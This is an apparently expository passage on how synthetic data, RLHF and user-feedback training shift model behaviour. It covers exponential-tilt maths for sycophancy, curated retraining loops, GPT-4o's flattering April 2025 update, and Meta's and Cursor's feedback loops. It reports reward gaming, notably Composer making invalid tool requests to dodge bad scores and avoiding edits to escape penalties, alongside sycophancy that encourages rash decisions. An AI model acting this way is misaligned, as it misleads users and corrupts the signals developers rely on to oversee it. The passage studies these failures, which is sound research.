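The gain from rephrasing may also be smaller for developers who already filter their data carefully. Kang and co-authors compared rephrased text with unfiltered webpages, and rewriting a messy page in clean English fixes some of the problems that filtering would remove. They also found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced better training text than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter version did no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes did worse.

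The researchers trained only one round of models and didn't use them to generate the next dataset, so the results can't show whether small losses of variety would add up. They do show that a large share of generated text need not damage the first model trained on it. Commercial practice also suggests this. Microsoft used textbook-style text in pretraining its Phi models. According to Kang and co-authors, Microsoft's researchers report that such text helps with reasoning but may weaken a model's factual knowledge.

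### From a more uniform web to more uniform models

None of the web studies tracked the text they measured into a later model's training data. The generated share of that data may differ from the 24% reported for web pages, because the 24% includes pages that a model only revised, and because developers filter and deduplicate pages before training. Developers can also keep using crawls from before 2022, which makes their practice closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. Deduplication removes copies, but it would keep differently worded pages that share the same tone and ideas.

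Greater uniformity on the web may also have causes other than chatbots. Satharasi and Iyengar measured the similarity of English Wikipedia articles from 2013 to 2025 and found that it was already rising before chatbots were publicly available. They attribute the early rise to older software for translation and standardising text, but did not test this explanation. Changes in Wikipedia's subjects or editing rules could also explain it.

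No production model is known to have collapsed because of text from the web. Dolezal and his co-authors treat it as a risk for future models, and Kang and co-authors describe the large-scale evidence as limited. The lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring, because early collapse is easy to miss. A more direct test would be to train identical models on equal amounts of text from a 2021 crawl and a 2026 crawl, with the same filters, and compare how much rare material each can still produce. At the sizes Kang and co-authors used, this would take only a small fraction of the computing power they used.

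## How rewarding some responses shifts all of them

A single round of reinforcement learning can change a model's style, because it makes high-scoring responses more likely and others less likely. If training works perfectly, a short formula gives how much each response's probability changes.

### The tilt

With the usual penalty for drifting from a saved copy of the model, developers want, for a given prompt, the new distribution that maximises

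average reward − (1/b) × KL divergence of the new distribution from the old

where b is the strength of optimisation. When b is small, the penalty is heavy and the model barely moves. When b is large, the reward dominates.

At the optimum, shifting a tiny amount of probability from one response to another brings no further gain. The shift changes the average reward by the difference between the two responses' rewards, and it changes the penalty by 1/b times the difference between their values of log(new/old). These have to balance for every pair of responses, so log(new/old) must equal b times the reward plus a constant. With r(y) for the reward of response y, this gives

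new(y) = old(y) × exp(b r(y)) / Z

The normaliser Z is the average of exp(b r) over the old model's responses, and it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This reweighting is called an exponential tilt.

A response becomes more common if its exp(b r) is above Z and rarer if it is below, so a decent response can become rarer just because others score higher. Two responses with the same reward keep the same ratio of probabilities. A response with zero probability stays at zero because the reward only multiplies existing probabilities.

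Sampling at a low temperature is also a tilt. Raising each response's probability to the power 1/0.9 is the same as setting b to 0.11 and using the response's log-probability as its reward.

The formula assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the exact optimum, which practical algorithms only approximate. The formula also treats each prompt separately, although a real network uses the same weights for all prompts.

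### How far a trait moves

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the tilt to calculate what happens to any trait of a model's responses. Let g be 1 for a response that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't. Their Theorem 1 gives

change in the trait's share = Cov(g, exp(b r)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the old model's responses. The proof is short. The trait's new share is the average of g × exp(b r) under the old model, divided by Z. Subtracting the old share, which is the average of g, leaves the covariance divided by Z. The theorem holds at any strength b, and g can be any bounded quantity, such as the fraction of sentences that end in an exclamation mark.

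For a yes-or-no trait with an old share of p, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(b r) among responses with the trait and m₀ is the average among the rest. Suppose 1% of responses open with a compliment, these responses have a reward of 0.5, all others have 0, and b is 1. Then m₁ is exp(0.5), or about 1.65, m₀ is 1, and Z is 1.0065. The share rises by 0.64 percentage points, to about 1.6%. In terms of odds, the calculation is even simpler: the tilt multiplies the odds of a compliment by 1.65.

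The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the responses show the trait, and the same reward advantage would then raise the share from 50% to 62%. If the model almost always or almost never shows the trait, one round changes little. Shapira and his co-authors point out that a sycophantic reward has almost nothing to amplify when a model is confident enough to give the same answer whatever the user believes.

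A trait can also spread without anyone rewarding it. Suppose half of a model's replies are warm, and 20% of the warm replies contain an emoji, compared with 5% of the others. Raters reward warmth and ignore emojis. If a round of training on these rewards multiplies the odds of a warm reply by 1.65, the share of warm replies rises from 50% to 62%, and the share with an emoji rises from 12.5% to 14.3% because emojis and high rewards tend to occur together. After ten such rounds, nearly all replies are warm, but the share with an emoji levels off at about 20% because a warm reply with an emoji gets no more reward than one without.

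If a trait has no covariance with exp(b r), the tilt does not change its share, so any change comes from sampling drift or errors in training.

### Weak and strong pressure

When b is small, exp(b r) is about 1 + b r. The change in the trait's share is then about b × Cov(g, r), so its direction depends only on whether responses with the trait have a higher average reward than the rest. Shapira and colleagues prove that if this covariance is positive on average over a set of prompts, the trait becomes more common when b is small enough.

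Under stronger optimisation, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average reward. Suppose that half of a model's responses flatter the user and all of these earn a reward of 1. Of the honest responses, 90% earn 0 and 10% earn 3. Flattery has the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.3. At b = 0.5, its share of responses rises from 50% to 55%. At b = 2, its share falls to 15%, because exp(b r) grows so quickly with r that the few honest responses earning 3 outweigh all the flattering ones. A developer who tested only b = 0.5 would therefore wrongly expect stronger optimisation to increase flattery.

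If a few sycophantic responses receive extremely high rewards, strong optimisation can increase sycophancy even when honest responses receive higher rewards on average.

### From preferences to a reward

Developers usually fit a reward model on the assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, that the difference between two rewards determines how often raters prefer one response to the other. The probability that response y wins against y′ is

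1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

A reward advantage of 0.5 corresponds to winning 62% of comparisons. At b = 1, the compliments in the example would need only this advantage, which they would have if raters chose the version with a compliment 62 times out of 100 when the two versions were otherwise alike.

Sycophantic responses can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than honest ones. Suppose nine tenths of a model's sycophantic responses beat honest ones 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth are so obviously wrong that they win only 1% of the time. Sycophantic responses then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average reward is 0.09 lower. The reward model has to give the obviously wrong responses very low scores because they lose so consistently, and those scores pull down the average.

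Shapira and his co-authors prove that the average log-odds of winning, log(p/(1 − p)), has the same sign as the average reward gap. They assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and preferences that the chosen formula can describe exactly. If the formula describes them only approximately, the result still holds when the bias is large compared with the error.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are part of the cause, reward models trained on ratings from people who asked the questions themselves should be more sycophantic than those trained on ratings from independent raters. The paper proposes this but doesn't test it.

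### Picking the best of several responses

A developer can also use a reward model without training on its scores, by generating N responses to a prompt and returning the one with the highest reward. This is best-of-N sampling. Let U(y) be the probability that a fresh response from the model scores no higher than y. If no two responses tie, Shapira and his co-authors show that the trait's share changes by

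N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Selecting the best of N responses depends only on their ranking, so a small difference in score has the same effect as a large one. Suppose 1% of responses open with a compliment, and all of them score at least slightly higher than every response that doesn't. Then 3.9% of outputs will open with a compliment when N = 4, and 14.9% when N = 16. Selection can make a response at most N times as common, whereas a tilt has no such limit.

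The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from SycophancyEval. This test set adds a user's mistaken belief to a question or has the user challenge the model's answer. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. For each prompt, the researchers instructed a model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored all 128 with public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

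Agreement had a higher average reward than correction on about 30% to 40% of prompts. This figure was similar for all the reward models, and slightly higher when the user pushed back with "Are you sure?".

Part of the gap may come from style. The researchers used different instructions to produce the agreeing and correcting responses, so the two groups may also have differed in length, confidence or friendliness. They did not control for length or for how positive the tone was.

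The measured gaps predicted the effect of selection. The researchers applied best-of-N to ordinary responses from a different, supervised fine-tuned model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned one, but this is weaker evidence for the theory because a full training run can change many things about a model.

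The theory also suggests a way to keep agreement with false beliefs from increasing, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with one. The smallest sufficient penalty is (1/b) log(m₁/m₀), or zero if agreement isn't increasing. For the compliments, it would be 0.5, which cancels their advantage. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one keeps the result closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary training would have produced. But it requires a reliable detector for agreement, because a model trained against a faulty one may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

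### What repetition does to a 1% trait

Developers update their models repeatedly, and the outcome depends on which model the penalty measures drift from. If each round starts from the latest model and penalises drift only from that model, n rounds multiply the original probabilities by exp(n b r), exactly as one round at n times the strength would.

The compliments start at odds of 1 to 99, and each round multiplies the odds by 1.65. They appear in 1.6% of responses after one round, 11% after five, 60% after ten and 95% after fifteen. The first rise, from 1% to 1.6%, is easy to overlook, but the share grows by almost 50 percentage points between rounds five and ten, even though raters' preferences stay the same.

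If every round instead penalises drift from the original model, the best distribution is the same each time and the share stays at 1.6%. Drift doesn't build up across rounds because the penalty applies to the total change since the original model. This also stops useful improvements from building up, so a developer has a reason to measure drift from a more recent model.

Adding reference data has an effect somewhere in between. Suppose each new model trains on a mixture of tilted output from the last model and a fixed body of text in which 1% of responses open with a compliment. With half reference data, the trait's share s settles where

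s = 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × (share after tilting s)

which gives about 2.6%. Smaller amounts of reference data lead to very different results:

| Reference data in each round | Share at which the trait settles |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 40% | 7% |
| 50% | 2.6% |

The steep change occurs around 39% reference data. While the trait is rare, each round multiplies its share by about 1.65 times the fraction of the data that is generated. If more than 61% of the data is generated, this factor is above 1 and the trait grows until it is common. With less generated data, the trait persists only because the reference data keeps supplying a little of it. A stronger preference raises the amount of reference data needed to keep the trait rare. If the reward tripled the trait's odds in each round, about two thirds of the data would have to be reference data.

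Wei and colleagues derive a formula for this resting point that covers any number of response types, assuming preferences stay fixed and people choose among very many candidates.

### Retraining on what people picked

The same tilt can occur without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Users of the image generator Midjourney receive four pictures for each request and can ask for a larger version of one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB contains these enlarged pictures, so training on it means training on users' choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a developer repeats such a process.

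In each round of their mathematical model, a person picks one of K outputs with probability proportional to exp(r). The next model trains only on the picks and reproduces their distribution perfectly. As K grows, the update approaches the tilt with b = 1. Ordinary next-word training on selected text would therefore move a language model in the same way as RLHF, even though the training data contains no scores or rejected responses.

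The shift is smaller when people choose among fewer drafts. In one round, compliments rise from 1% to 1.24% with two drafts, to 1.41% with four, and to 1.64% with very many. Unlike best-of-N, this selection doesn't keep getting stricter as drafts are added, because a person who picks in proportion to exp(r) sometimes takes a lower-scoring draft.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least

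((K − 1)/K) × Var(exp(r)) / exp(r\*)

where r\* is the highest reward that the first model can reach. Improvement is therefore fastest when outputs differ a lot in quality. It also uses up those differences, and in the long run the variance of the reward goes to zero. The theorem requires rewards with an upper limit and a first model that sometimes produces outputs close to it.

The outputs stop varying in reward, but they can still differ in other ways. If the first model gives some probability to outputs with exactly the top reward, the series converges to those outputs in their original proportions. For example, if raters liked "Sure" and "Great question" equally and better than any other opening, both would survive at their original ratio, apart from sampling drift.

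Ferbach and his co-authors also analyse rounds that mix picks with reference data, starting from a model that matches the reference data. The average of exp(r) then stays above its starting level. If the picks make up less than 1/K of the data, or 25% with four drafts per choice, the KL divergence from the reference data also stays within a fixed limit. With four drafts and 20% picks, the limit is 2 bits, and no output can become more than four times as common as it is in the reference data.

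They tested the theory on toy data and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each round, the current model generated 50,000 images, and a program kept 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate the generated images within ten rounds.

In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction. This reward wasn't tied to any particular class, but the class proportions still became steadily more unequal, presumably because the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than others. Emojis spread with warmth in the same way. When the researchers used real photographs for two thirds of the training data, the average reward still rose, but the classes remained roughly equal.

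### When users' tastes move too

Ferbach and his co-authors treat people's preferences as fixed, while Wei and his co-authors let them change. Wei's mathematical model describes each output by a list of features, such as its topic or tone, and users' tastes by which of those features they lean towards. The closer an output's features are to users' tastes, the higher its reward. After each round of picking and retraining, tastes move a set fraction of the way towards the average features of the retrained language model's output.

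Without reference data, the model can end up producing only one output, with users' tastes fully adapted to it. This can happen with any output, depending on where the model and users start. If the model already produces an output often enough and users already lean towards it, its share grows to 100% and users' tastes follow, provided no other output has the same features. Two outputs with identical features would earn identical rewards, so picking could never favor one over the other.

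The proof applies only when one output starts with a large advantage. If outputs share no features, the leading one must already make up more than seven eighths of what the model produces. The experiments suggest that much smaller advantages can also lead to one kind of output dominating. In one, an image model initially produced all ten CIFAR-10 classes about equally, and simulated users started with a strong preference for airplanes. After 20 rounds, more than 95% of the images were airplanes. When the users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead.

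Tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output per round in these runs, too little to have caused the lock-in. Raising the rate to 30% delayed it. The model was still drawing a mixture of classes at first, which pulled tastes towards a mixture and weakened the preference for airplanes. Tastes swung back only once airplanes had become common. When users picked their favorites much less consistently, the classes stayed close to equal over the 20 rounds.

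Wei and his co-authors prove that, with enough reference data, there is exactly one stable outcome, and the model and its users reach it from any starting point. Even when preferences are very weak, this guarantee requires more than five sixths of the data to be reference data. At the sharpness of choice used in the main experiments, generated data would have to make up less than one part in ten billion. The researchers acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case.

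Much less reference data worked in practice. When 90% of each training set was real photographs, the class proportions stayed close to equal whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats. But users' tastes moved only 1% of the remaining distance toward the model's output each round, or about 18% of the total distance in 20 rounds, so these runs can't show that tastes would also have converged.

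The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-2 and news stories on four topics. Without reference data, when users initially preferred sports, sports stories made up more than 90% of the output after ten rounds. An initial preference for science and technology had the corresponding effect. Using real news stories as reference data reduced the effect. The topic proportions fluctuated more than the image class proportions did, and GPT-2 didn't produce equal proportions even when trained only on a balanced set of real stories. Fitting errors of that size could hide a mild drift in style.

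A developer can also choose reference data to protect specific classes. Wei and his co-authors wanted four of the ten image classes to each stay above 8% of the model's output while users preferred airplanes. When reference data made up half of the data and was drawn evenly from all ten classes, the four ended between 5.9% and 7.7%. When it made up only a third but came almost entirely from the four protected classes, they ended between 8.4% and 11.3%. A similar attempt to keep world news at 15% of GPT-2's output reached only 14%. The method also requires the developer to know in advance which classes to protect, which is harder for styles that nobody has thought to measure.

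### Preferences that conflict

Users rarely agree on one style. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, considered two preferences, for example one for short answers and one for long ones. Each time a person picks an output, the first preference applies with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. When there are many candidates, each round multiplies an output's probability by

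q × exp(r₁)/Z₁ + (1 − q) × exp(r₂)/Z₂

where each Z is the average of the matching exponential. If the preferences are completely opposed, every pick under the first comes from the short answers and every pick under the second comes from the long ones. Short answers then make up a share q of the next training set, whatever their share was before, so neither style can eliminate the other.

Real preferences overlap, because someone who wants short answers will sometimes accept a long one. Falahati and colleagues prove that both styles survive if the overlap is small enough compared with q and 1 − q. For example, if each preference applies half the time and favours its own style by a net reward gap of 2, the share of short answers eventually stays between 42% and 58%. As the gap grows, the share approaches q.

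The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the two sets of near-best outputs don't overlap, and that the first model can produce both. It also assumes that there are very many candidates and that every output outside the two sets loses probability in every round. That last assumption is demanding because it excludes a compromise that both groups like fairly well. In simulations with two clusters of points, variety fell sharply when the two favourites were close together, and the model converged on a compromise between them.

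Falahati and his co-authors also describe the result as a bargain between the two groups. If each group would otherwise have to accept the other's favourite, the mixture with share q maximises the product of their gains, with each gain weighted by how often that group chooses. This describes how the process divides influence, but whether the division is fair depends on whether q is fair.

On CIFAR-10, a single preference left images about as varied as one class. Two equally frequent preferences left the equivalent of three equally common classes, and five left the equivalent of 5.4. But when one of two preferences applied only 40% of the time, variety fell to the equivalent of 2.2 classes, and at 30% it fell almost to the level of a single class.

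The minority's favourite might have vanished because people chose among too few outputs. When a person chooses between two outputs, the share of a rare one can at most double. If the preference for it applies 30% of the time and people almost never choose it otherwise, its share shrinks to about 0.6 of its previous value in each round. In general, if the preference applies a fraction q of the time and people choose among K outputs, a rare favourite can survive only if q × K is above roughly 1. This limit disappears when K is assumed to be infinite. A minority taste may therefore need either more outputs per choice or its own supply of reference data.

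The researchers also retrained GPT-2 with two preferred word counts. Its texts stayed more varied in length when the two targets were further apart. This is a favourable case because length is easy to measure and separate. Two groups that disagree about jokes but both enjoy a friendly tone would have much more in common, and that shared preference could still push out other tones.

### Curation that backfires between models

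When a model trains only on its own output, having people select more of that output increases the model's average reward. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that this can fail when two models train on each other's output. In the analysis, each model trains on a mixture of real data, unselected generated data and generated data that people picked. The generated data can come from either model, and the two models' users may have different preferences.

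They first show when such a pair settles down. Each model's loss must be smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). The possible data must be bounded, small changes to a model must cause only small changes in its output and rewards, and both models need enough real data in every round. Neural networks don't have strongly convex losses, so the theorem is only a guide for language models. However, Zhang and colleagues report that their experiments followed the predicted pattern without these assumptions.

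If one developer slightly increases the share of picked data near the stable point, the direct effect is to move that developer's model towards its own users' preferences. The increase also has an indirect effect, because the model's changed output enters the other model's training data, and the resulting change in the other model feeds back to the first in the next round.

Suppose two companies' models train partly on each other's output, and the first company's users like short replies while the second's like long ones. If the first company trains on more of the short replies its users pick, the second company's model also learns from shorter text. But the first model still receives text that the second company's users picked for its length, which weakens the effect of the extra curation. If the change that comes back through the second model opposes the direct effect and is larger, the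 extra curation leaves the first company's users with replies they like less.

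## Products trained on their users' reactions

Calculations about reward assume that every response has a known score, but a company that trains a deployed chatbot on its users' behaviour has to infer that score from thumbs ratings, hearts, thank-you messages and return visits. These signals cost little to collect and come from the product's intended users. But a warm reaction alone doesn't show whether the user was responding to a correct reply, a kind one or the end of the conversation.

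### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. Users complained that the new version praised them excessively. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also backed up users' doubts, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions.

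OpenAI trains each update with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning on several rewards, such as correctness, safety and whether users like a response. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' clicks sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

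A primary reward can lose influence when another reward gains weight, even if its own scores don't change. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply 0.3 lower than a plain one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.5 higher. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs reward has 20%, the flattering reply's combined score is 0.14 lower than the plain one's. With equal weights, it is 0.10 higher, so training makes flattery more common.

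The new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and launched it, and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which reflect much the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had made many versions of the update and tested the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI released the one that users preferred and were more likely to return to daily. Choosing a version this way selects again for what users like.

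Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the flattery came from the thumbs reward. The company called its explanation an early assessment and suggested that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. It published no test in which only the thumbs reward changed, and the rollback removed every change at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people inside the company concluded more firmly that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

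Flattery was already a problem before the April update. OpenAI went back to a late-March version, one of those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. The thumbs data may not have been entirely new either. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as one of its usual training signals and wrote that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

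### Changing only the reaction reward

Meta has published the kind of comparison that is missing for GPT-4o, using "love" reactions instead of thumb ratings. Users of its Meta AI chatbot give these reactions to about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict them. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, changing only the weight on predicted "love" reactions and keeping helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

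| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

People often use a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to receive a heart. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear. Both heart-trained versions ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question. Their replies also became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks.

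Because the versions differed only in one weight, these changes can be attributed to the heart reward. This is better evidence of cause than anything public about GPT-4o, but it concerns cheerfulness and farewells. It doesn't show that rewarding hearts makes a model agree with users' mistakes. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals.

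Hearts rose only slightly in absolute terms, from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,280 at the highest weight. For the middle version, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. That calculation assumes that prompts are independent, but one person can send many, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Meta chose heart reactions as a training signal partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. But people who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back, so this correlation doesn't show that training for hearts keeps anyone using it.

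### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a much longer loop at Meta. Between early 2024 and April 2025, the company built 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement, but the main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, not from users' clicks. Each version went through roughly the same steps:

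1. Users chat with the current model. Programs filter the conversations for privacy and safety, remove near-duplicate prompts and limit any one character to 3% of the sample.
2. Annotators choose the more engaging of two replies. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite some of the weak replies.
3. Meta trains a reward model to predict the annotators' choices, and smaller models to predict user signals, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes.
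4. In rejection sampling, a model writes several replies to each prompt. A program keeps the highest-scoring one if its score passes a threshold, and the kept replies become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of high-scoring replies to fixed conversation histories.
6. A week-long A/B test compares the new model with the current one. Engagement breadth measures how regularly people use the product, and depth measures how much they use it if they use it at all.

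Meta reported that seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the improvement was unrelated to how the model wrote. For example, adding image generation in version 9 raised breadth by 1.7%.

Version 12, from November 2024, was the exception. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, the highest rate for any version. On prompts from internal traffic, the rate was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards kinds of replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably.

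Meta's reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's comparisons but only 57.2% of October's. When annotators held the conversations themselves, agreement fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, about the same as guessing. Training on each new batch restored most of the lost accuracy, but a developer who keeps optimising against an old reward model relies on increasingly inaccurate scores.

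Nie and colleagues also describe a spike in emoji use in versions 11 and 12. They write that they changed the annotation guidelines and the training data to bring it down in versions 13 to 15. The figures in their appendix don't show the spike. Emojis appear in 15.9% and 16.7% of responses from versions 11 and 12, compared with 20.2% in version 10 and 27.8% in version 1. The appendix gives no figures for versions 13 to 15. The text may refer to another measure, such as emojis per response, but it's unclear how large the spike and the correction were.

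After version 12, Meta set a limit of 65% for the reward model's win rate, with 60% as the ideal, and began treating a large gap between user and internal traffic as a warning. Version 13 stayed under the limit and increased depth by 19.4%. But the limit doesn't separate version 12, the one failure, from the good versions. Version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth, while version 11 reached 66.5% and increased depth by 18.2%. Version 12 stands out more for its low internal win rate, although one failure isn't enough to establish a rule.

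### What a thumbs-up measures

User signals contained useful information. Meta's models for predicting thumbs-up and continued conversation ranked its chatbots in much the same way as the annotators' reward model. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made these signals unsuitable as a direct reward.

Users often give feedback late. They rarely give a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question, even when the better answer it leads to gets one. A model that predicts thumbs-ups therefore scores long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the model credits friendly closings for earlier help. This probably also explains the extra goodbyes in the heart experiment.

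The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differs by type of chat, for example between romantic role-play and image requests, so a reward model can predict many reactions from the type of chat, regardless of the reply. It can also use signs in earlier turns that the user was already satisfied.

In the exponential tilt, a bonus that depends only on the conversation so far cancels out, because every possible reply to that prompt gets it. The type of chat and the user's earlier mood therefore matter mainly when a reply can earn the bonus, for instance by sounding more like role-play, or when a program compares scores between prompts. Meta had a problem with such comparisons when it looked for difficult prompts by choosing those with low average scores. Longer conversations scored lower for reasons unrelated to difficulty, so role-play and romantic prompts were overrepresented by a factor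 of four. Meta switched to choosing prompts whose possible replies varied most in score.

Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, Meta used the user-signal models only to help rank replies in rejection sampling, not for reinforcement learning.

### Emojis that the reward model could not see

Hiding a trait from the reward model doesn't necessarily stop the trait from spreading. In one test, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48.

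They attribute the rise to conversation history. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text before it, so it copies emojis from earlier turns. This explains why emojis appear, but less easily why they became more common during training. The reward model may have given higher scores to replies that suited the tone of a chat, and in some chats those replies also contained emojis. The covariance theorem allows for this, since a trait can spread along with a rewarded one even if it isn't rewarded itself. Repeating the test with emojis removed from the conversation histories as well would show how much copying contributes.

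If Nie and colleagues are right, a model's output can also return to training through the prompts. These contain real chat histories, which include replies from earlier versions of the model. A new version can pick up the earlier versions' habits from these histories, even if nobody trains it to reproduce the replies.

Meta therefore began cleaning its prompts too. Its chatbot had been overusing phrases such as "OMG" (about 4%) and "mind blown" (about 3%). The company removed or reduced repeated phrases in both the fine-tuning examples and the reinforcement learning prompts, and the phrases became 60% less common in live chats. Because Meta cleaned both at once, the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from cleaning the prompts.

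### Thanks for a failed attempt

A written reply can explain more than a click, but people are often polite about failure. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when a small model learns from such replies while it works. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and each night a program fine-tuned it on the attempts a judge had accepted. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's average score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

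In another condition, a second small model acted as the judge and saw only the request and the simulated shopper's reaction. When the shopping model bought nothing for a shopper who wanted loafers, the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave the attempt full marks. In three of the five runs, the shopping model learned from one to three attempts like this on the first night. Scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered.

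Kongsilp uses "collapse" to mean that the model mostly stopped completing purchases. This loss of ability differs from model collapse, which is primarily a loss of variety.

Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the earlier judge. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances than the earlier judge, 59% compared with 70%. After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the runs whose judge had access to the true outcome. By day 60, these four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of the attempts they learned from had succeeded. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp didn't test whether that caused the decline.

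Even a judge that interprets every reaction correctly can't recover information the user never had. In a simulated customer service test, customers couldn't see whether the agent had made the right database changes. They often thanked it sincerely after it had failed, and 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures. Over 30 days, a larger Qwen3 model's completion rate on its test tasks fell from 23% to 4%. The rate still fell to 13% when the model learned only from verified successes, so mistaken thanks can't explain the whole decline.

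All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shopper. With so few lessons a night, one bad example also matters far more than it would in a commercial system. But real users face a similar difficulty. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a business plan can tell at once whether the answer is pleasant, but may not find out for months whether it was sound.

### Where user feedback has helped

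Programmers can often check an answer by running it, and several companies have improved coding tools by training on what programmers do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its coding agent Composer. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, retrains the model and can release a new version every five hours. In A/B tests, the measure of edits that remained in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

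The rewards still had loopholes. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program for reading files. Composer could then avoid a bad score on a task it was likely to fail by making an invalid request. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs data was instead biased against clarifying questions, so the direction of the drift depended on how each company assigned credit.

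Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating easier to catch, because they are trying to get something done. This is plausible for an agent that stops editing code. Relying on users to catch the problem worked less well for GPT-4o, whose flattery helped it pass the test with users.

Cursor reports that after training on users' responses, a separate model that suggests code as people type made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If users had the same number of chances to receive a suggestion, they accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer they didn't want. The acceptance rate alone would make the gain in useful code look larger.

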